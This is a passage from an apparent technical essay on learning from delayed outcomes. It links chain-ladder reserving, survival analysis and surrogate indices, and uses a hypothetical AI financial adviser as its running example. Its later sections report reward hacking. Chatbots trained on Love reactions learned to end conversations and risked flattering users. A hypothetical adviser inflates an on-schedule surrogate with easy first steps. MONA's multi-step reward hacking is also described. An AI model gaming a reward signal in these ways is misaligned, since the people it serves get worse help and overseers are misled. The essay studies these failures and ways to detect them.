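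- from 3 to 6 months: 99/231 = 0.429, and 1 − 0.429 = 0.571 = 1/1.75
- from 6 to 9 months: 42/189 = 0.222, and 1 − 0.222 = 0.778 = 1/1.286
- from 9 to 12 months: 10/100 = 0.1, and 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 = 1/1.111

Going back from month 12 to month 3 gives 0.9 × 0.778 × 0.571 = 0.4. This is the Kaplan-Meier calculation with time reversed, so a failure "survives" a period if it had already happened when the period began. The product is therefore the developed share F, the share of failures that come in the first three months. Its inverse is the chain-ladder factor of 2.5.

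The match would hold even if the numbers in the table were less regular, because one minus the reversed hazard is the count at the start of a period divided by the count at its end (here 132/231), and the development factor is the reciprocal of that fraction. Hiabu (2017), in *On the relationship between classical chain ladder and granular reserving*, derived the correspondence from individual claims in continuous time.

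An insurer has to work backwards in time because a claim enters its data only when someone reports it. To calculate an ordinary hazard of reporting, the insurer would need to know how many accidents are still unreported, which is the number it is trying to estimate. Statisticians call such data right-truncated, as distinct from censored data, where the unresolved cases are at least on record. Reversing time avoids this problem because, for any cohort of accidents at least six months old, every claim that took six months or less to arrive is already on file. *Continuous chain-ladder with paid data* (2019) points out that the calculation then needs no count of the cases at risk.

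Because the AI developer has a list of all 4,000 pieces of advice, it can estimate the failure rate forward in time with ordinary hazards or backward with reversed hazards, but the results differ. The pooled Kaplan-Meier estimate, which uses ordinary hazards, was 11.2 percent, while the chain-ladder projections, which use reversed hazards, averaged 12 percent. An ordinary hazard divides the failures at a given age by all the advice that had not failed before that age, including advice that never will, so it mixes how much advice fails with how soon it fails. A reversed hazard divides the failures at a given age by all failures up to and including that age. Doubling a cohort's failures at every age leaves its reversed hazards unchanged, so a bad cohort does not distort the estimate of the delay.

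In return, the chain ladder must assume that failures take equally long to appear in every cohort. *Smooth backfitting of proportional hazards with multiplicative components* (2017) describes this as independence between the starting date and the delay. Hiabu also found that grouping dates into periods can bias the method if cases are spread differently within different periods. Suppose the adviser worked throughout each quarter instead of on its first day, and demand surged in December. Q4's advice would then be newer than usual at the end of the year, so fewer of its failures would be visible and a factor of 2.5 would be too low.

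### What actuaries have done with the identity

Pittarello, Hiabu and Villegas (2025), in *Replicating and extending chain-ladder*, use the identity to borrow models from demography. They divide the new failures in a period by the earlier failures plus half the new ones, on the assumption that new failures arrive evenly during the period. From three to six months this gives a rate of

99 / (132 + 99/2) = 0.545

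and the development factor follows exactly:

(2 + 0.545) / (2 − 0.545) = 1.75

Demographers calculate death rates in almost the same way, and they have long had models in which the rate depends on cohort and calendar year as well as age. Pittarello and colleagues fit such models to claims. On 30 public claims tables, they ranked six models by how well each predicted the latest year. The chain ladder had an average rank of 3.07, and the version with a cohort effect had the best average, 2.47. On American commercial car insurance, adding a cohort effect cut the error in the total reserve from 14 to 0.3 percent. Not every case improved, and for workers' compensation the model that did best on recent data still missed the eventual total by 39 percent.

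A cohort effect would be hard to use for the newest advice. Q4 has been observed at only one age, so it has no growth ratio of its own. The developer would have to extrapolate Q4's effect from older cohorts.

Hiabu, Hofman and Pittarello (2023), in *A Machine Learning Approach Based on Survival Analysis for IBNR Frequencies*, let the reversed hazard depend on the features of each claim. They multiply a common baseline by a risk score from a Cox model, a neural network or a set of decision trees, then convert the result into development factors. At every delay, the developed share for one kind of claim is therefore the share for another kind raised to a fixed power. In the earlier example, 60 percent of loan failures and 20 percent of takeover failures were visible after three months, so the power would be about 3.15, because 0.6 raised to that power is 0.2. An ordinary Cox model cannot describe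 these two kinds of advice because their hazards cross during the year, but the reversed hazard can be higher for takeover advice throughout.

### Development factors and importance weights

The weight that Yasui and colleagues put on a visible Q4 failure is the true failure rate divided by the visible one:

0.15 / 0.06 = 2.5

This weight equals the chain-ladder factor, 1.75 × 1.286 × 1.111. The failure rate p cancels out because the visible rate is p × 0.4, so an actuary can calculate the weight without knowing p.

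The weight on a piece of advice that has not failed is

0.85 / 0.94 = 0.904

Here p does not cancel out. With a final failure rate of 10 percent and the same delays, the weight would be 0.90 / 0.96 = 0.938. The chain ladder has no counterpart to this second weight because insurers don't keep files on accidents that never happened. A developer needs both weights because training on the 60 failures alone would teach the model that all advice fails.

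Calcetero Vanegas, Badescu and Lin (2024), in *Claim Reserving via Inverse Probability Weighting*, explain the equality with the theory of surveys. They treat all payments that an insurer will eventually make as a population and those already made as a sample from it. If payment i has probability πᵢ of being in the sample, the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, a standard tool for unequal samples, gives the total as

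Σ Yᵢ / πᵢ

where Yᵢ is the amount, or 1 when the insurer only wants a count. Each claim thus has its own development factor, 1/πᵢ. The ordinary chain ladder follows from two assumptions. Claims of the same age must all have the same π, whatever their features, and the delay pattern must not change over time.

The loan and takeover example shows how estimates go wrong when the first assumption fails. Q4 had 45 visible loan failures and 15 visible takeover failures. Their correct weights are 1/0.6 = 1.67 and 1/0.2 = 5, which give 75 eventual failures of each kind. A common weight of 2.5 gives 112.5 loan failures and 37.5 takeover failures. The total is still 150, so an insurer would have the right reserve, but a model trained with these weights would learn that loan advice is three times as risky as takeover advice.

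Very young cases make the weights unstable. If only 2 percent of failures appear in the first week, each of those gets a weight of 50, so one such failure can noticeably change the estimate. Calcetero Vanegas and colleagues suggest replacing the smallest probabilities with larger ones, but warn that this biases the reserve downwards.

Even where the two assumptions hold, the methods can use the data differently. Yasui and colleagues learn the delay from an artificial cutoff date and assume that enough time has passed since then for every label to be final. With a twelve-month delay, this leaves only Q1, where 40 of the 100 failures came in the first three months. The chain ladder also uses the partial growth of Q2 and Q3. A standard-error formula for Kaplan-Meier curves, applied in reverse, gives an error of about 0.03 for the developed share of 0.4 with all three quarters, compared with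 0.05 with Q1 alone.

### Filling in the final values

The usual chain ladder moves an unfinished cohort forward one period at a time. Richman and Wüthrich start from the oldest cohort and work back to the newest, filling in one final value at each step:

1. Q1 grew from 90 failures at nine months to 100 at twelve, a factor of 1.111. Applying it to Q2 gives 99 × 1.111 = 110.
2. Q1 and Q2 now have final values of 100 and 110, and had 70 and 77 failures at six months. The factor from six months to the end is 210/147 = 1.429, so Q3's final value is 84 × 1.429 = 120.
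3. The three older cohorts have final values of 100, 110 and 120, and had 40, 44 and 48 failures at three months. The factor is 330/132 = 2.5, so Q4's final value is 150.

The estimate for Q2 helps to produce the estimate for Q3, but this isn't circular, because a filled-in cohort has exactly the growth that the previous factor implies and so doesn't change that factor. At step 2, the total of 210 is the 189 failures at nine months multiplied by 1.111. Dividing by 147 gives 1.286 × 1.111, the product of the ordinary factors. The same argument works at every step and for any table.

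Lorenz and Schmidt had already proved this result in 2016, under the name "grossing up method", and had called the method "irrelevant in practice". Richman and Wüthrich learned of this from a reader after they released their paper, and added a note acknowledging the earlier proof. But they think that judgment is too pessimistic now that machine learning can use the filled-in values as training targets.

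### Replacing the factor with a neural network

Each step of the recursion predicts a claim's final value from what the insurer knew about it at a certain age. The training target is the real final value or, where that is missing, a filled-in one. Richman and Wüthrich replace the factor with a neural network that predicts each claim's final cost from its payments so far and other features. They train one network for each age, starting with the oldest claims, and use each network's predictions as labels for the next.

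In the backward method, the network predicts the final value directly from the information already on file, which avoids a problem with step-by-step forecasts. Suppose a model predicts next quarter's failures partly from whether the client has complained. To forecast two quarters ahead, the developer must first forecast the complaint. That forecast might be 0.46, but the model learned only from clients recorded as 1 (complained) or 0 (had not), so it has no sound way to use a value in between.

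Richman and Wüthrich tested this on two sets of old claims whose final costs they already knew. In the first set, which had 66,639 accident claims over five years, the chain ladder underestimated the remaining cost of reported claims by 3.9 percent and the networks by 1.5 percent. Predictions for individual claims hardly improved. In the newest year, the typical error fell from 8.24 to 8.18, because most of the variation was chance.

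Retraining the networks with the true final values instead of the filled-in ones gave a total that was 1.9 percent too low, about the same as before. For a developer, this is the paper's most useful result, because it suggests that estimated labels can sometimes train a model about as well as real ones. But it comes from one dataset with stable delays and many claims.

On 21,991 liability claims, the chain ladder's predicted total was 25 percent too low and the networks' was 17 percent too low. Two claims that grew unexpectedly large caused much of the shortfall. The networks' inputs included adjusters' estimates of each claim's cost. Removing these estimates made predictions for the newest individual claims worse, but the total was then only 14 percent too low. A more accurate total therefore does not guarantee more accurate labels. A follow-up, *One-Shot Individual Claims Reserving* (2026),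 found that ordinary linear regression could also predict individual claims very well, so a developer may not need a neural network.

The main danger is that errors spread from one cohort to the next. If the developer filled in 120 failures for Q2 instead of 110, the estimate for Q3 would rise from 120 to 125.7 and the one for Q4 from 150 to 157.1. A 9 percent error in one cohort becomes an error of about 5 percent in each of the two younger ones. To limit this, Richman and Wüthrich rescale each network's predictions so that their total matches the total of the labels it was trained on.

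The advice example needs a further correction because advice that has not failed may have no history from which to predict, whereas each of Richman and Wüthrich's reported claims has one. If the only input is whether a piece has failed yet, the recursion fills in 108.9, 114.6 and 122.8 failures for Q2, Q3 and Q4, instead of 110, 120 and 150. The average over all four cohorts is then 11.2 percent, which equals the pooled Kaplan-Meier estimate. The network gives Q4's surviving advice the later failure rate of older and better cohorts, because none of its inputs reflect Q4's bad start.

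The developer could add each cohort's early failure rate as an input, but only three older cohorts are available to learn from. A simpler remedy is to scale up the labels for Q4's 940 surviving pieces until they sum to 90, the number of further failures the chain ladder projects. Richman and Wüthrich likewise recommend using chain-ladder or Bornhuetter-Ferguson projections to keep the networks' predictions within reasonable limits.

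### Where the methods still differ

| | Insurers' projections | Survival analysis | Delayed-label learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | totals for each cohort | individual cases, including those with no event | individual cases, often in a continuous stream |
| Outcome | number of events or amount of money | whether and when an event happens | usually a yes-or-no event, sometimes an amount |
| Covariates | separate tables for different groups | in Cox models and their successors | in nearly every method |
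| Prior expectation | central to Bornhuetter-Ferguson and Cape Cod | absent from Kaplan-Meier and Cox, possible in Bayesian versions | rare |
| Verdicts later reversed | totals can fall | needs a model with several states | needs a second model, for example for refunds |
| Events beyond the oldest cohort | a "tail factor" chosen by judgement or from a fitted curve | needs an assumed curve | usually excluded by a fixed time limit |
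| Uncertainty | standard errors and ranges, often too narrow | standard errors and confidence bands | usually a single prediction |

Insurers have been slow to adopt methods that use data on individual claims. Calcetero Vanegas and colleagues cite a 2016 survey in which more than 90 percent of insurers relied mainly on the chain ladder or its variants, and almost none used individual methods even as a check. *On the use of case estimate and transactional payment data* (2026) cites a proof that individual methods do better in large portfolios when each claim has a single payment. Advice that can fail only once resembles this case, but 343 failures are too few to count as a large portfolio. Training requires individual data anyway.

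Dollar losses can develop at a different speed from failure counts. Suppose each of Q1's 40 early failures cost the client $10,000 and each of the 60 later ones cost $20,000. The early failures are then 40 percent of the count but only $400,000 of the $1.6 million lost, or 25 percent. The factor for scaling early figures up to the final total is therefore 4 for losses and 2.5 for counts. A developer who trains on losses should also use losses to estimate the delay.

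Reversed verdicts cause a problem for survival methods. If 3 of Q2's 99 failures turned out to be successes, the count would fall to 96. An actuary could use a factor of 96/99, or 0.97. But the reversed hazard would be −3/96, and a probability cannot be negative. The chain-ladder arithmetic still works, but the result is no longer a survival estimate.

No method can use the table to estimate failures that take longer to appear than the oldest cohort has existed. The twelve-month limit in the advice example hides this problem. If 5 percent of all failures came after month twelve, the projection for Q4 would be 150 / 0.95 = 158, but the developer would need outside information to choose that percentage. Hiabu and colleagues require starting dates that span more time than the longest delay, a condition most new AI products don't meet.

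The survey and insurance methods also give the same standard error. If failures appear independently, the Horvitz-Thompson standard error for Q4's total is 15, as it was with the chain-ladder formula for counts. The simpler formula that Calcetero Vanegas and colleagues use would give zero, because it measures differences between the weighted claims and all 60 failures have the same weight. The figure of 15 treats the developed share as known. Including the share's error of 0.03 raises the standard error to about 19.

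### What each field could borrow

Insurers could take individual labels and covariates from machine learning without giving up the chain ladder. The methods of Hiabu and colleagues produce development factors, which regulators and actuaries already understand and can compare with the usual ones.

When cohorts differ in quality, survival analysts could borrow the idea of estimating the delay from failures alone. They could also use an outside expectation for a cohort with little history, as the Bornhuetter-Ferguson method does.

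Advertising researchers have a way of handling sparse data that the other fields could use. Tejera Vicente and colleagues divide the waiting period into windows, which leaves few purchases in each, so they also train the same network to predict a more common outcome, such as whether the user clicks. The advice developer has only ten failures in the last three months of the year, and training the network to predict client complaints as well might help it find useful features.

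Machine-learning developers could in turn check totals, as actuaries do. The soft labels for Q4's surviving advice were 0.066 for each of 455 pieces of loan advice and 0.124 for each of 485 pieces of takeover advice. They add up to 90 failures, which matches the chain ladder's projection. The exponential curve in Chapelle's model would fail this check. If it matched the developed share at three months, its labels for Q2's 901 surviving pieces would add up to about 23 further failures, while the chain ladder projects 11. The developer could find this error before training on the labels, without waiting for Q2 to finish.

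## Using early indicators in place of the late outcome

The methods so far mainly use failures and the time that passes without one, but a developer often has more information than that. If advice given in January is going to fail in October, the client may already have missed a payment in February. The missed payment could then serve as a surrogate for the late outcome.

A good surrogate lets a developer learn from one decision before making the next. Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020), in *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, call an outcome long-term if it arrives too late for the next decision. By that definition, a twelve-month outcome is long-term for a developer who retrains the adviser every quarter, but a one-month check on the client's progress is not. The developer could run twelve one-month comparisons in the year it takes one cohort to finish.

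### From an early measurement to an expected outcome

Suppose the developer asks every client after one month whether their plan is on schedule. In Q1, 200 clients were behind, and the advice eventually failed for 60 of them (30 percent). Of the 800 who were on schedule, it failed for 40 (5 percent).

The developer now wants to test a revised adviser and randomly assigns 1,000 new clients to it and 1,000 to the existing one, which for simplicity performs as it did in Q1. After a month, 200 of the existing adviser's clients are behind schedule, compared with 120 of the revised adviser's. Q1's failure rates give these expected totals:

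- existing adviser: 200 × 0.30 + 800 × 0.05 = 100 failures
- revised adviser: 120 × 0.30 + 880 × 0.05 = 80 failures

The revision appears to prevent 20 failures per 1,000 clients, and the developer knows this eleven months early.

The 30 and 5 percent are values of a *surrogate index*, the late outcome Y that one would expect given the early measurements S and the client's starting characteristics X. The developer estimates it from historical cases, H:

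Ỹ = E_H[Y | S, X]

The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed the method in 2019 as a way to combine many early measurements into one prediction. Let A be the version of the adviser that a client gets, and let ⟂ mean "is independent of". The average difference in the index between the two groups equals the true difference in the late outcome if three assumptions hold:

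1. Random assignment: A ⟂ (S(a), Y(a)) | X, where S(a) and Y(a) are the results a client would have with version a. Every client must also have some chance of getting each version.
2. Surrogacy: A ⟂ Y | S, X. Once the developer knows a client's early measurements, knowing which adviser the client had does not improve the forecast. This is *Prentice's condition*, which the biostatistician Ross Prentice formulated for clinical trials in 1989.
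3. Comparability: Y has the same distribution, given S and X, in the old cases and in the experiment. In the example, Q1's 30 and 5 percent must still apply.

The developer can guarantee the first assumption by assigning clients at random. The other two concern how advice fails, and the developer cannot check them directly until the late outcomes arrive.

To choose between advisers, a developer needs to know which is better, but not by how much. Yang and colleagues prove that the index leads to the best choice for every kind of client as long as it gets the sign of each effect right. If the revision really prevented 5 failures instead of the estimated 20, the developer would still be right to adopt it.

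Noise in the measurements is a fairly mild problem for this reason. A client may say that a plan is on schedule without having checked. Lal, Imbens and Hull (2026), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies*, show that noise makes the index understate an effect. If k measurements all reflect one underlying condition, such as the client's financial health, and their errors are independent, the index recovers this share of the true effect:

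kσ_S² / (kσ_S² + σ_E²)

Here σ_S² is the variance of the condition and σ_E² is the variance of the noise. If the two are equal, a single measurement recovers half of the effect, so a revision that prevents 20 failures seems to prevent 10. Four measurements recover 80 percent. When several conditions matter, the index most understates effects that work through the conditions it measures worst. If it measures staff retention less accurately than cash flow, it could favour a revision that helps clients' cash flow over a better one that helps them keep their staff.

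### How an index can point the wrong way

Suppose the revised adviser gets plans moving by recommending more borrowing. Fewer clients are behind after a month, but debt adds 4 percentage points to everyone's risk of failure, whether or not they are on schedule. The true number of failures is then

120 × 0.34 + 880 × 0.09 = 120

The index still gives 80, because the debt affects the outcome through a path that the schedule question does not measure. The developer would adopt the revision as an improvement, although it causes 20 more failures per 1,000 clients. A larger experiment would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it. Hung and Chen (2026), in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, explain that nobody can estimate such a direct effect from data in which the new treatment and the late outcome never appear together.

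An index can also fail when the surrogate carries the whole effect. Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments*, give the example of a streaming service. People with more free time watch more and are also less likely to cancel, so the historical data exaggerate how much extra viewing prevents cancellations. The equivalent for advice might be cash reserves, which help clients both to stay on schedule and to survive if they fall behind. Q1's totals could have come from two groups that the developer did not distinguish:

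| Clients | Behind schedule | Failure rate if behind | On schedule | Failure rate if on schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large reserves | 100 | 5% | 700 | 4% |
| Small reserves | 100 | 55% | 100 | 12% |

Now suppose the revised adviser gets 90 clients with large reserves back on schedule, but 10 more clients with small reserves fall behind. The number behind drops from 200 to 120, so the index again predicts 20 fewer failures. But getting the 90 clients back on schedule prevents about one failure, and the 10 falling behind causes about four, so about three more clients fail overall. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse.

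The developer could have solved the problem by recording clients' reserves and including them in X. Hung and Chen show how to correct for a hidden factor using two indirect measures of it, such as test scores and surveys of motivation in a study of job training. On data from Job Corps, an American training programme, their method's estimates were close to the experimental results in cases where the ordinary index was biased.

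Another remedy is to use past experiments. A company that has run many randomized tests can compare how much each change moved the surrogate with how much it later moved the outcome. Random assignment balances free time or cash reserves between the groups, apart from chance differences. Those differences matter when the effects are small, because a group that happens to contain more enthusiastic users will look better on both measures. Bibaut and colleagues therefore split the users in each test and estimate the early effect from one part and the late effect from another, so that the same chance difference cannot affect both estimates. Their method still assumes that a given improvement in the surrogate improves the outcome by about the same amount for everyone, which is false in the cash-reserves example.

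### Heart drugs and cancer drugs

The best-known case of a misleading surrogate comes from medicine. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart-attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die, and that the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed those beats. Investigators in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) enrolled patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed, and randomly assigned them to stay on a drug or take a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, more than double the death rate on placebo (26 of 743), even though the surrogate had improved as intended.

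Doctors still need surrogates, because waiting for survival data also has drawbacks. In AIDS research, for example, the amount of virus in the blood responds to treatment long before survival does. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (Bibaut, Kallus and Lal, 2024) cites evidence from cancer research that scientists favour treatments they can evaluate quickly when choosing what to study.

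The results for cancer drugs are mixed. American regulators can grant accelerated approval based on a surrogate, such as tumour shrinkage, and require a later trial to confirm the benefit. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed 46 such approvals from 2013 to 2017. After more than five years, trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of them. Some of the other drugs may also work, since seven were still awaiting a final decision. But regulators had converted 29 to regular approval, including at least nine with no demonstrated benefit of either kind.

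### Discounts at the Boston Globe

Yang and colleagues tested the surrogate index on learning a rule for choosing actions, a problem closer to training an adviser. *The Boston Globe* wanted to know which digital subscribers to offer a discount. A discount costs money immediately and pays off only if it keeps someone subscribing for longer, so the newspaper cared about revenue over three years.

The first experiment, in August 2018, covered about 45,000 subscribers. The researchers chose 806 of them at random, with higher odds for those who seemed likely to cancel, and cut their price from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks. As surrogates, they used each subscriber's revenue over the next six months and the number of articles read in each of 20 sections of the website. They used older records to estimate how these measurements predict three-year revenue, then trained a rule to offer discounts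 to the subscribers whose predicted revenue would rise most.

The rule offered discounts to 21 percent of subscribers. Based on the index, it would raise three-year revenue by $40 per subscriber, with a 95 percent confidence interval of $10 to $75. In July 2019 the researchers used the rule, with some added randomness, in a second experiment on about 95,000 subscribers. This experiment had six offers, including a gift card and a simple thank-you email. The rule they learned from it sent about a quarter of subscribers only the email, and its estimated gain, also based on the index, was $30 per subscriber. Together the two rules were worth a projected $4–5 million over three years, based on the index rather than on revenue received.

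To check against real outcomes, the researchers waited until they had 18 months of actual revenue from the first experiment and trained another rule on that. The rule trained on six months of surrogates earned $8 less in actual revenue per subscriber than the one trained on the true outcome, but the difference was not statistically significant (the confidence interval ran from $24 less to $5 more). Rules trained on early revenue alone, over any period from one to six months, did not detectably beat offering no discounts, and neither did a rule trained on an index built from just the first month. The discount lasted eight weeks, so after one month nobody had yet reacted to the price going back up.

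This result is encouraging, but the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The two rules made the same choice for 72 percent of subscribers, so the comparison depended on the other 28 percent, and few people had received a discount. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) also says the comparison had low statistical power.

### How often early and late results disagree

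Online platforms have far more experience with this problem than publishers or AI developers, because the largest run tens of thousands of experiments a year, most of them lasting only a few weeks. Sigerson and colleagues report on a one-day workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most agreed that an effect rarely changes sign between the short and the long run. They also thought published research exaggerates the problem of such reversals, because reversals make more interesting papers.

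*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used the first 14 days of 200 Netflix tests of recommendation algorithms to predict each test's 63-day result. The early and late conclusions agreed about 95 percent of the time. The agreement is less impressive because about 79 percent of the 63-day results showed no significant effect, so always predicting "no effect" would have been right that often. The 63-day outcome was also an average that included the 14 days used to predict it.

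The figures for launch decisions are more informative. Of the changes that Netflix would have launched after two weeks, 79 percent were significantly beneficial at two months, and none were significantly harmful. The two-week results identified 65 percent of the changes that were beneficial at two months. Netflix would therefore need about 53 percent more tests to find as many improvements, but it could run up to four times as many tests if each lasted only two weeks. A company with plenty of ideas to test would find more improvements this way.

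Netflix later adopted a new early metric that combines several measurements. The company compared candidates by estimating how much its long-term target would have gained if it had used each one to make launch decisions. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes this comparison, which used 123 past tests, and Netflix had since computed the chosen metric for 257.

The workshop's participants named three areas where reversals are more common: changes to the quality of content, aggressive efforts to make money from players of games, and some pricing experiments. Most of the public examples that Sigerson and colleagues list concern quality:

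| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality rules from its ranking | higher activity after one month, with about 0.4% more posts and other items viewed | lower activity after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | 0.5% less watch time after three weeks | watch time recovered within three months and then rose |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | less time spent | more time spent after a year |
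| Bing made its search results worse on purpose | users put more effort into refining their searches | users came back less often |

An AI adviser is probably more like these exceptions than like the typical platform test. Training changes the quality of its advice, and clients may need months to notice that it has got worse. A developer who judged the adviser by how much clients used it could, like Bing, mistake their extra effort for interest.

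The evidence that reversals are rare is also weaker than the number of experiments suggests. Sigerson and colleagues say systematic evidence is scarce because long experiments are expensive and teams usually stop the ones with very bad early results. Effects can also change size without changing sign. When Pinterest added notification badges to its app, daily users rose by 7 percent at first, but the gain later shrank to 2.5 percent. At the music service Pandora, the effects of showing more or fewer advertisements could more than double between two months and a year.

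The participants preferred simple surrogates and found that the early value of the long-run outcome itself is often hard to beat. In the advice example, that would be the failures known so far. This surrogate works badly when the outcome is a rare, one-time event, such as a travel booking or a failure of advice. They also preferred to learn the link between early and late results from experiments rather than historical records. That requires at least as many long experiments as there are measurements in the index, and a developer whose first cohort has just finished has no such experiments.

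### Training against a surrogate

Netflix used its index to judge changes that engineers had made for other reasons. By contrast, a training algorithm that uses an index as its reward searches for whatever raises the index, including things that do not improve the outcome. Bansal and colleagues saw this in their simulated wholesaler, where a same-day score for onion orders rose while 90-day profit fell.

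Suppose the developer rewards the adviser for every client who is on schedule after a month. The adviser could learn to give clients very easy first steps, so that only 50 report being behind instead of 200. The index would then predict

50 × 0.30 + 950 × 0.05 = 62.5 failures

If the easy steps don't change the plans, there will still be 100 failures. The 150 clients who moved into the "on schedule" group still have a 30 percent risk of failure, so the failure rate in that group rises from 5 to 8.9 percent. The relationship between being on schedule and failing was real in the historical data, but it no longer holds after training.

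This violates comparability. Yang and colleagues describe how it could happen at a newspaper. If only devoted subscribers normally read a certain section, reading it predicts loyalty, but an offer that gets casual subscribers to read it won't make them devoted. A workshop participant gave a more blatant example, which Sigerson and colleagues call "metric gaming". If activity on day 7 has predicted activity on day 60 in past tests, a team could raise its day-7 figure by notifying users every seven days, without making anyone more likely to stay.

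### Language models trained on user reactions

Some developers have trained language models on signals chosen partly because they predict whether users return. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the "Love" reaction, a heart that users of Meta's AI chatbot can attach to an answer. They counted new users as retained if they were active between 8 and 14 days after their first day. The odds of retention were 8 percent higher when a user's first-day share of Love reactions was 10 percentage points higher, and 5 percent higher for the same difference in thumbs-up reactions.

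The researchers trained a reward model to predict which answers would get a heart, and then trained three versions of the chatbot with different weights on that prediction. They also rewarded all three versions for helpfulness and safety.

| Weight on Love | Love reactions in live use | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
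| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a Love reaction at the end of a pleasant conversation, so answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average answer to get one. The two versions trained on Love reactions learned to bring conversations to a close. They asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the one with the highest weight sometimes repeated its goodbyes to a user who was typing gibberish.

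The same reward model had worked very well as a measuring tool. Across ten chatbot versions that nobody had trained directly on Love reactions, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the reaction rate in live tests. Love reactions also increased when the model was used for training, as it predicted, but training cast doubt on whether more reactions would lead to better retention. The live test measured the rate of Love reactions, and Han and colleagues leave training for retention to future work.

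The rise in Love reactions, from about 0.1 to 0.128 percent of answers, was also too small to improve retention much. If a rise of 10 percentage points is associated with 8 percent higher odds of retention, a rise of 0.028 points would increase the odds by about 0.02 percent, even on the generous assumption that Love reactions cause people to return.

Another team at Meta compared its reward model's ratings with what users did afterwards. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a social chat model trained mainly on the preferences of paid annotators. The team ran a seven-day live test of engagement for each version it released to the public. Seven of the eight public versions did better than the model they replaced, the exception being version 12. On conversations from real users, the reward model rated version 12's answers above its predecessor's 70.7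 percent of the time, compared with the 50 to 65 percent that was normal for successful versions. In the live test, however, engagement per active user fell by 2.9 percent.

There had been a warning before the release, when the reward model preferred version 12 only 43.7 percent of the time on conversations from internal testers. The team now treats a large gap between the two figures as a sign of trouble and aims to keep the preference rate below 65 percent.

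Nie and colleagues also built models to predict users' reactions, but decided against using the predictions directly as rewards in reinforcement learning. Users tended to skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asked a clarifying question and to give it for the final answer, so a model trained on thumbs would learn to avoid asking. Users also gave it at the end of conversations, where flattery is common. An adviser that stopped asking questions and started flattering its clients would get better early ratings while becoming a worse adviser. The team uses the predicted reactions only to help choose training examples, which puts less optimization pressure on the predictions.

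Surrogates also go out of date as the model changes. Nie and colleagues trained a reward model on data up to September 2024. It picked the answer that annotators preferred in 72.5 percent of that month's comparisons, but in only 57.2 percent of October's, where guessing would give 50. Adding the October data raised the figure to 72.1 percent. The team could update the reward model within weeks because annotators judge answers immediately. The developer of the financial adviser would have to wait a year for new cases to finish before re-estimating how well an on-schedule plan predicts success.

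Partial results can reveal the problem sooner. In the example of the easy first steps, the developer expects 5 percent of the 950 on-schedule clients to fail eventually. If these failures follow the usual timing, 40 percent of them, or 19, should be visible after three months. At the true rate of 8.9 percent, about 34 would be visible, far more than chance would explain. The developer would then have to stop trusting the surrogate, nine months before the cohort's final results.

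## Judging advice when it is given

The developer's last option is to grade the advice without using any of its consequences, even a client's report after one month. An expert or a second AI model reads each piece of advice on the day the adviser gives it and grades it on what anyone could know that day. The grader checks whether the adviser asked about the client's debts, compared the alternatives, and stated risks that the evidence supports. All 1,000 pieces of Q4 advice could have grades in early October. Supporters also have two arguments for this approach that don't depend on its speed.

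### Good decisions that end badly

In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked students to rate other people's decisions. In one case, a doctor chose to perform a bypass on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve the man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients died from it. Students rated the doctor's thinking as better when they read that the patient had lived than when they read that he had died, although they had the same information the doctor had when he decided. The students whom the researchers asked about this said that the outcome should not affect their ratings, even though it had.

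A label that records only the outcome has this bias. If a hundred doctors made the same decision for a hundred such patients, about eight would be labeled "failure" and the rest "success", even though their reasoning was the same. The effect of luck averages out only over many cases.

Hiding the result from the grader removes the bias, and grading on the first day does so automatically.

### Supervising the process

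The second argument concerns what a model learns when training rewards distant results. It grew out of *process supervision*, in which graders score each step of a model's work instead of only the final answer. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two kinds of grading on school mathematics problems. Both produced similar shares of right answers, but models trained on final answers alone more often reached them through faulty reasoning. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained one model to grade steps and another to grade whole solutions by their answers, then used each to pick the best of many attempts at harder problems. The step grader's picks were right 78 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the whole-solution grader.

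Step grades are not enough if training still adds them to later rewards, according to Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each step i to maximize the sum of all rewards from then on:

rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T

An early step therefore earns credit for anything it does to raise later rewards, including things that no overseer would notice or want. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, call this *multi-step reward hacking*. Their alternative, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), maximizes only

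rᴵ + rᴬ

at the current step. Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later, which the overseer makes without seeing what happens. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

Suppose the AI adviser first helps a client to set targets for the year and then recommends a plan, and the developer counts the advice as a failure if the client misses the targets. An overseer gives demanding targets a grade of 0.8 and easy ones 0.3. Clients meet the demanding targets 70 percent of the time and the easy ones 95 percent. If the first grade has a weight of one tenth, the total rewards are:

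- demanding targets: 0.08 + 0.70 = 0.78
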